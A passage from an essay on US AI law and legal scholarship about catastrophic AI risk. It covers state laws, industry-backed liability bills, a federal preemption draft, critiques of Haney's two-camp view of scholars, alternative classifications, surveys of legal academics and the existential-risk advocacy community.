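Discrimination is the main exception, and it matters because bias was one of Calo's leading examples. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, when Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law. But Colorado had no frontier-model law to compete with the 2024 law. According to Hayden, the state's governor had worried that the original law would hamper new technology, and the Trump administration had cited it as an example of "woke" regulation. These pressures explain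 the retreat better than fear of extinction does.

Counting laws is a crude test because a law that only sets up a study group counts as much as one that makes companies pay damages. Hayden found that only 33 of the 276 laws placed specific duties on companies or others that develop or use AI. We also can't tell from the counts what legislators would have done if nobody had warned of extinction. But the warnings haven't stopped states from passing many laws about present harms.

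### Rules the companies would like

The evidence is better for Calo's suspicion that AI companies would use the subject to seek easier rules. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability if a frontier model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it published a safety plan and did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said this set the bar "very low", and Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible".

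The case also shows that fear of catastrophe doesn't always suit the industry. Weil is worried about catastrophe himself, and Anthropic, whose leaders have often warned about AI's dangers, opposed the bill too. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI later endorsed a different Illinois bill that requires independent audits, although it had opposed similar efforts before. These public positions don't show what the companies' lobbyists asked for in private.

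Calo's point about China also has some support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how leading companies present AI as a race against hostile states, so that lenient regulation seems like "the only patriotic option". But one can make this argument without mentioning extinction. In 2010, McGinnis argued against regulation by citing the rivalry between states, while dismissing fears of uncontrollable machines.

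The closest thing to the bargain Calo feared was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, with $100 million a year for a federal centre to oversee them. In return, it would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

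Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, works mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court had earlier struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which are under federal control. A chatbot law that a company could obey only by retraining its model might be struck down for the same reason.

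Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's reduced law and a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override state laws that protect children from chatbots. Congress would then have given up rules about present harms to gain rules about rare disasters.

Fear of catastrophe did not create the demand to override state laws. Obernolte had supported an earlier proposal that would have overridden them and put almost nothing in their place, and Hayden writes that technology lobbyists had sought the broadest override they could get. But concern about severe risks did help win Democratic support. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to back the draft. Her statement is the best evidence that such concern can help the industry get what it wants, though she cited cyberattacks,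 not extinction.

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI still opposed the draft's override of state laws. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he told Roll Call (2026) that this did not justify overriding state laws that did far more for child safety and consumers.

The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed the override. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the override in the new version is limited to subjects the federal law would cover. Capitol Releases reports that the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the revised bill.

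Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that would override state AI laws. The draft would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, which are not the easier rules Calo had in mind.

### Could present harms crowd out rare disasters?

The opposite worry is that lawmakers will focus on visible harms and neglect disasters that haven't happened yet. A committee can hear testimony from victims of sexual deepfakes, for example, but not from victims of a future pandemic that an AI system might help to cause. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead to "systematic neglect of certain risks". They note that defenders of tobacco in the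 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

The state figures fit this worry at least as well as they fit Calo's. Legislators passed dozens of laws on deepfakes for each one on frontier safety. Federal pressure may have widened the gap, because President Trump's December 2025 order exempted child-safety laws from its campaign against state regulation, while his administration opposed state laws on frontier models. The same caution applies here, though, because many deepfake laws extend existing criminal law to a new technology, and passing them probably took little time away from other legislation.

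Some measures can address both present harms and the risk of extinction. If a company has to test a model before release, its testers can look for dangerous advice about viruses and for conversations that encourage a child to self-harm. Reports of smaller failures can help the people affected now, and regulators can use them to learn which faults might become more serious in a stronger system. Casper and colleagues argue that regulation should first help governments identify and study AI's risks, which would be useful whichever danger proves greater.

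Whether rules on catastrophic risk also address present harms depends on how legislators write them. New York's definition of catastrophic risk is limited to very large harms, so a duty based on it would not cover a chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide. Illinois's SB 3261, which Anthropic supported instead of the bill OpenAI backed, addressed both kinds of harm by combining reporting of catastrophic risks with published child-protection plans and liability for a model that caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

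## Do two camps describe legal scholars accurately?

Lawyers who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI can support the same law if it covers both catastrophes and harm to children, as Illinois's SB 3261 does. This is some evidence against the idea that legal scholars form two camps. Haney based that idea mainly on three works, by McGinnis, Calo and Scherer, and only Calo's comes close to fitting Haney's description.

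Under Haney's definitions, a person can belong to both camps. One recognises the threats from "malicious and reckless use of AI", and the other thinks an AI apocalypse is science fiction. Calo held both views. He called the idea of a machine that wakes up and deliberately kills everyone "science fiction", but found it "perhaps more worrying" that a person or group might use AI to threaten society.

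Scherer, whom Haney puts in the other camp, wrote little about malicious use. He listed misuse by humans among the "familiar fears" that any new technology provokes, and added that many of the fears about AI "cut much deeper". He focused on machines that their makers can't predict or control. If Haney's definitions are read literally, Calo belongs in both camps and Scherer barely fits the one Haney chose for him.

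### What Haney's sources wrote

Haney quotes McGinnis correctly as saying that fears of uncontrollable machines are overblown. But Haney makes him the chief representative of scholars who call an AI apocalypse "merely science fiction", when McGinnis's complaint was that science fiction gives machines human motives. McGinnis wrote in a footnote that AI "is potentially friendly but not necessarily so". He also asked the government to pay for safe AI, which he would have had no reason to do if he were indifferent to the danger.

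McGinnis and Haney also have more in common than Haney acknowledges. Haney complains that legal scholarship has "either denied or relatively ignored" the accelerating progress of AI, citing only Calo's work. But McGinnis's earlier essay, *Accelerating AI*, relied on Moore's law, Kurzweil's forecasts and Good's 1965 paper, all of which Haney also uses to argue for urgency. They disagree about anthropomorphism, but McGinnis took his warning against seeing human motives in machines from the Singularity Institute, and Haney answers him with an argument by Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute.

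Haney's treatment of Calo is less careful. He writes that Calo thinks AI poses no existential threat and that AGI is merely the "stuff of graphic novels". But Calo limited his denial to the foreseeable future, and he also wrote "for now", which Haney leaves out. The phrase about graphic novels comes from page 434 of Calo's essay, two pages after the one Haney cites, and describes the path from a malicious act to the end of humanity. Calo's footnote to the phrase confirms this meaning by referring to *Watchmen*, a comic in which a human villain engineers a monster to destroy New York.

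Haney also stops quoting Calo one sentence too early. After warning against "disproportionate attention" to the apocalypse, Calo wrote that how much attention to give a remote but dire threat is "itself a difficult question of policy". Haney is still right about the essay's general direction, since Calo wanted lawmakers to spend most of their time on other things. Kolt later read him in much the same way.

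Haney's summary of Scherer is the fairest of the three. Haney describes the proposed agency accurately and says that Scherer did not specifically address the regulation of AGI. That is roughly true, since Scherer took no position on whether the existential scenarios were plausible and proposed a law meant to be useful either way. But this makes Scherer an odd representative of a camp that Haney defines as recognizing a threat.

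Haney offers weak evidence about the rest of the field. He cites a 2012 paper by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox in *Topoi*, a philosophy journal, to show that even the more progressive scholarship is almost entirely about narrow AI. In the passage he quotes, Yampolskiy and Fox complain about papers debating which school of ethics to build into machines. Their paper came out four years before Scherer's article and can't show what lawyers had written by 2018.

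Such summaries also have a less personal reason. To get an article into a law review, an author has to show that it adds something, and the easiest way is to say that nobody else has covered the subject. McGinnis, Scherer, and Arbel and colleagues all remarked on how little lawyers had written about it. Each had some justification, but the habit encourages short, unflattering accounts of earlier work.

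### Four questions instead of one line

The spectrum in Haney's conclusion runs from expecting AI to change human life soon to calling an AI apocalypse science fiction. It is no more accurate, because a scholar can hold both views. McGinnis belongs near both ends, since he expected machines to overtake people within decades but thought the fear of them exaggerated.

Haney fits neither camp, because he says that "neither camp fully understands AGI". He calls the existential threat from AGI "an immediate harm", but he is more hopeful on his last page than in the rest of the article, and he ends by calling AI "the key to maximizing the probability of prosperity" in an uncertain world.

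Asking each author four separate questions is more informative than sorting scholars into two camps. How likely is a catastrophe? How soon could it come? How much attention does it deserve now? Can law do anything about it?

| Author | How likely? | How soon? | How much attention now? | Can law help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGinnis (2010) | Probably manageable, but he can't rule out unfriendly AI | Computers may match the brain's raw capacity by 2025–2030 | A modest research programme, to grow if it works | Grants can, bans can't |
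| Scherer (2016) | Takes no position | Takes no position | Enough to pass a law that is useful either way | Yes, through certification and liability |
| Calo (2017) | Remote | Not in the foreseeable future | Some, but much less than present harms | Discusses law mainly for present harms |
| Haney (2018) | A grave threat, with no probability given | AGI in 2029 at the earliest, or about 2047 | Immediate action | Regulators must try, but no set of rules is enough |
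| Arbel and colleagues (2024) | Unlikely, and extinction less likely still | Too uncertain to justify waiting | Enough to justify a licensing system | Yes, if it covers development as well as use |
| Kolt (2024) | Nobody can say | Nobody can say | Much more than lawmakers give it | Yes, through several different safeguards |
| Salib and Goldstein (2024) | Conflict is the default with misaligned AGI | Once companies succeed in building AGI | Enough to begin a new body of law for AGI | Yes, if AI systems get contract and property rights |
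| Dickinson (2026) | Not his subject | Not his subject | Less haste, given past false alarms | Existing general law usually can |

A scholar's view of the danger from advanced AI is a poor guide to the policies they support. Arbel and colleagues agree with Calo that a catastrophe is unlikely, yet they would make developers apply for licences, while Calo feared that discussion of catastrophe would crowd out everything else. They differ over how a government should treat a small chance of an enormous loss. Haney and McGinnis disagree about the danger, but both fear that American regulation would help rival states.

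The last column leaves out further disagreement, because "yes" can refer to very different laws. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, welcomed the new proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI but called them insufficient, since an AGI could cause a disaster with no human involved. Haney wants regulators to act at once, even though he reports a consensus among AI researchers that "no set of rules" can control everything AGI regulation requires.

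Some of the apparent difference between the camps comes from the dates in the table. When Calo wrote in 2017, nobody had used a chatbot that could draft a contract, whereas Arbel, Kolt and the others had all seen one by 2024. Timing doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because Calo still considered the risk low in his 2023 essay, which is the better comparison.

Haney's division does work tolerably well on one narrow question, whether the risk of an AI catastrophe justifies major new legislation now. Arbel, Kolt, and Salib and Goldstein are on one side, and Calo and Dickinson are on the other. Scherer still doesn't fit, because his Act was supposed to be worth passing whatever the answer.

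### Three groups or four

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has a more popular classification. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* credits him with coining the term "AI triad" for three groups that dominate the debate. According to *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the page for a Harvard Law School course taught in spring 2026, accelerationists believe AI will dramatically improve human life, safetyists worry about catastrophic or existential risks, and skeptics doubt that AI will be so transformative and want to focus on existing problems such as bias.

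Haney's biggest mistake was to group McGinnis with Calo, although they held nearly opposite views of the technology. Zittrain's triad corrects this, since it would class McGinnis as an accelerationist, if an unusually cautious one, and Calo as a skeptic.

However, Zittrain's groups are communities in the public debate, and law professors are only a small part of it. The organisers of the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences*, which Zittrain moderated, invited speakers from the Roots of Progress, the AI Now Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Advocates tend to have clearer allegiances than people who write 25,000-word articles with many qualifications.

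Justin Curl of Harvard Law School adds a fourth group. His slide deck *AI Policy and the Legal System* arranges the debate along two axes. One runs from good to bad, and the other separates people who expect something like the internet from those who expect a "machine god".

| | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Without precedent, a "machine god"** | Accelerationists | Safetyists |
| **With precedents, like the internet** | Normalists | Skeptics |

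The new group, the normalists, includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to matter a great deal but to spread slowly, as electricity did. Calo is hard to place even among people who doubt an AI apocalypse. Like a skeptic, he wrote at length about biased and opaque software. But he also thought lawmakers could learn from earlier industrial revolutions and saw "reason for hope", which is closer to the normalists' view.

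Even with two axes, Curl's chart doesn't fit some reasonable people. Consider a lawyer who thinks AI has a 95 per cent chance of making life much better and a 5 per cent chance of ending it. The chart classifies her as an accelerationist because she expects mostly good results, but she may want stricter laws than many skeptics do. Her view is realistic, since 5 per cent was the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Much of the disagreement among lawyers is also about whether law can help, which neither axis measures.

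Curl separates the "normal technology" view into three parts: a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. A scholar can accept one without the others. Paul Ohm, for example, finds the prediction persuasive but thinks the prescription relies too heavily on resilience.

Curl barely mentions the two groups when he turns from worldviews to the design of laws. He asks which harm a law should address, which companies or people it should make responsible, and what existing law already covers. He lists preventing harm and responding to it afterwards among the things a legislator should weigh, and notes that his considerations "are not mutually exclusive". A safetyist and a skeptic could agree on a fair number of these questions.

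### What surveys of lawyers can tell us

*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter, 2022) provides the most relevant figures on legal academics as a group. It reports a survey of 516 of them, at leading universities in the English-speaking world, about the legal protection of future generations. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects various groups and how much it should. They wanted people in the far future to have two and a half to three times as much protection as they thought the law now gives.

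About 74.5 per cent of participants agreed that there are feasible and predictable legal ways to influence the world at least a hundred years from now. When asked about a thousand years from now, 40.9 per cent agreed, which was still more than the share who disagreed. Liberal and conservative academics gave similar answers.

According to Harris, who summarised the survey for the Effective Altruism Forum, 56 per cent of respondents thought law could help with risks from AI, compared with 84 per cent for climate change. Even if all 516 people answered, chance alone could move the AI figure by about four percentage points either way, but that is small compared with the 28-point gap.

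The gap is hard to interpret because academics with opposite views of the danger could have given the same answer. An academic might have doubted that law could help because she thought the danger imaginary, like some of Haney's science-fiction camp, or because she thought it real but beyond the reach of any court or agency, which is close to what Haney feared. To distinguish these views, the survey would have had to ask separately how likely a catastrophe is.

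The sample also has limits. It was international, so it doesn't isolate American opinion. Harris reports that 88.6 per cent of the participants were professors and 80.4 per cent were at least somewhat liberal. Martínez and Winter had their results by 2021, before ChatGPT, and some of those professors have probably changed their minds about AI since. A survey of academics would also have missed two of the four writers who began this dispute. Scherer was practising at a law firm when his article appeared, and Haney was running a company a year after leaving law school.

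Martinez and Winter cite similar answers from over a thousand American adults, but they go too far in concluding that concern for the far future is "a democratic mandate". When answering the questions about protection, participants could move a slider from 30 to 80 without giving anything up. They also wanted more protection for people alive today, and more for them than for future generations. Their answers don't show whether they would accept slower medical research or higher taxes to reduce a remote risk, which is the question a legislature would face.

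A more recent survey covered AGI directly but drew on a different population. For *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026), The National Law Review questioned 85 people from legal practice, universities and legal technology companies. Its four baseline topics were the likelihood of AGI in the near term, the replacement of junior lawyers, punishments for fabricated court filings and the state of law schools. None was about catastrophe, and a group of 85 that mixes three professions would reveal little about scholars in any case.

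### Lawyers who work on existential risk

A recognisable camp of concerned lawyers does exist, although it became organised only after Haney wrote. *Existential advocacy* (Bliss, 2022) is the first empirical study of it. Bliss, who teaches law at the University of Denver, spent a year studying legal professionals who work to reduce existential risks. His research was qualitative, so he examined a small community closely rather than surveying opinion across a large one.

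He found that, while many lawyers who want to change society begin with a client or group whose grievance they share, these advocates begin by ranking the world's problems. They use formal procedures intended to reduce their own biases, then look for legal work that might do the most good. They value admitting uncertainty, and colleagues are supposed to welcome dissent. This differs considerably from Haney's picture of a field in which each side is sure of itself.

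Bliss also noticed that it is difficult for the advocates to speak for people who do not exist yet, and cannot correct them, while also listening to a wide range of people who are alive now. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), the final version in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, adds that their method of ranking causes creates tension when they try to recruit a broader movement. Outsiders may not like to hear that their own causes are a low priority.

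The study can't show how common such views are, because Bliss chose people already committed to the work. He also ends with recommendations for how the movement should adapt as it grows, so he is advising it as well as studying it. Bliss (2026) lists a forthcoming book, *The Maybe?! Movement*, which is also about uncertainty. It covers AI and "the politics of deep uncertainty" and is due from Stanford University Press in 2027.

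### Institutions and money

The Legal Priorities Project did much to organise this work. Winter, its founder, told the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) that legal scholars should choose research questions by asking which of the world's problems matter most, then considering what law could do about them. The project's own ranking led it to focus on future generations. Winter accepted that others might rank problems differently, but said they should be "explicit about how and why".

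The project's research agenda, listed by the legal research blog beSpacific, had ten authors and appeared in January 2021. The project later became the Institute for Law & AI, a name that shows AI had become its top priority. Martínez and Winter (2023) both list the institute as an affiliation in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*. The people who found that legal academics want more protection for future generations therefore belonged to an organisation founded to promote it.

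The institute's work does not fit neatly into one camp. It republished Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, but it also hosts a guide to AI policy, presented in slides by Curl, that lists deepfakes, bias and lost privacy among the harms. The institute's Charlie Bullock opposed the June 2026 federal draft on frontier safety as written, partly because of how it might affect state child-safety laws.

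The earlier authors don't divide into camps by their personal contacts either. Scherer, McGinnis and Calo had all listened to the same people and reached different conclusions. Scherer thanked six people for comments on his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, and Daniel Dewey, who also worked on the safety of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute ran an article about Scherer's proposal before it appeared in print. McGinnis, the supposed sceptic, repeatedly cited MIRI's predecessor in his argument for friendly AI. Calo refers to the Future of Life Institute's events when he says he has heard computer scientists describe doomsday.

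Research funding deserves the same scrutiny whatever its source. Donors who fear extinction pay for research on it, and they may prefer scholars who find the danger serious. Technology companies also fund research, and they gain if lawmakers decide that a danger is imaginary or that weak rules are enough. Calo warned that a government without its own experts must rely on the "self-interested word of private firms (or their proxies)". Such a government would depend just as much on the word of safety organisations.

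A funder's interest is a good reason to check the data and to notice when authors report something inconvenient, but it can't show that an argument is wrong. Martínez and Winter reported that, of the risks they asked about, legal academics had the least confidence that law could help with AI, a result that an institute for law and AI is unlikely to have wanted. They deserve credit for reporting it, as would a scholar with a grant from an AI company who recommended strict liability for its products.
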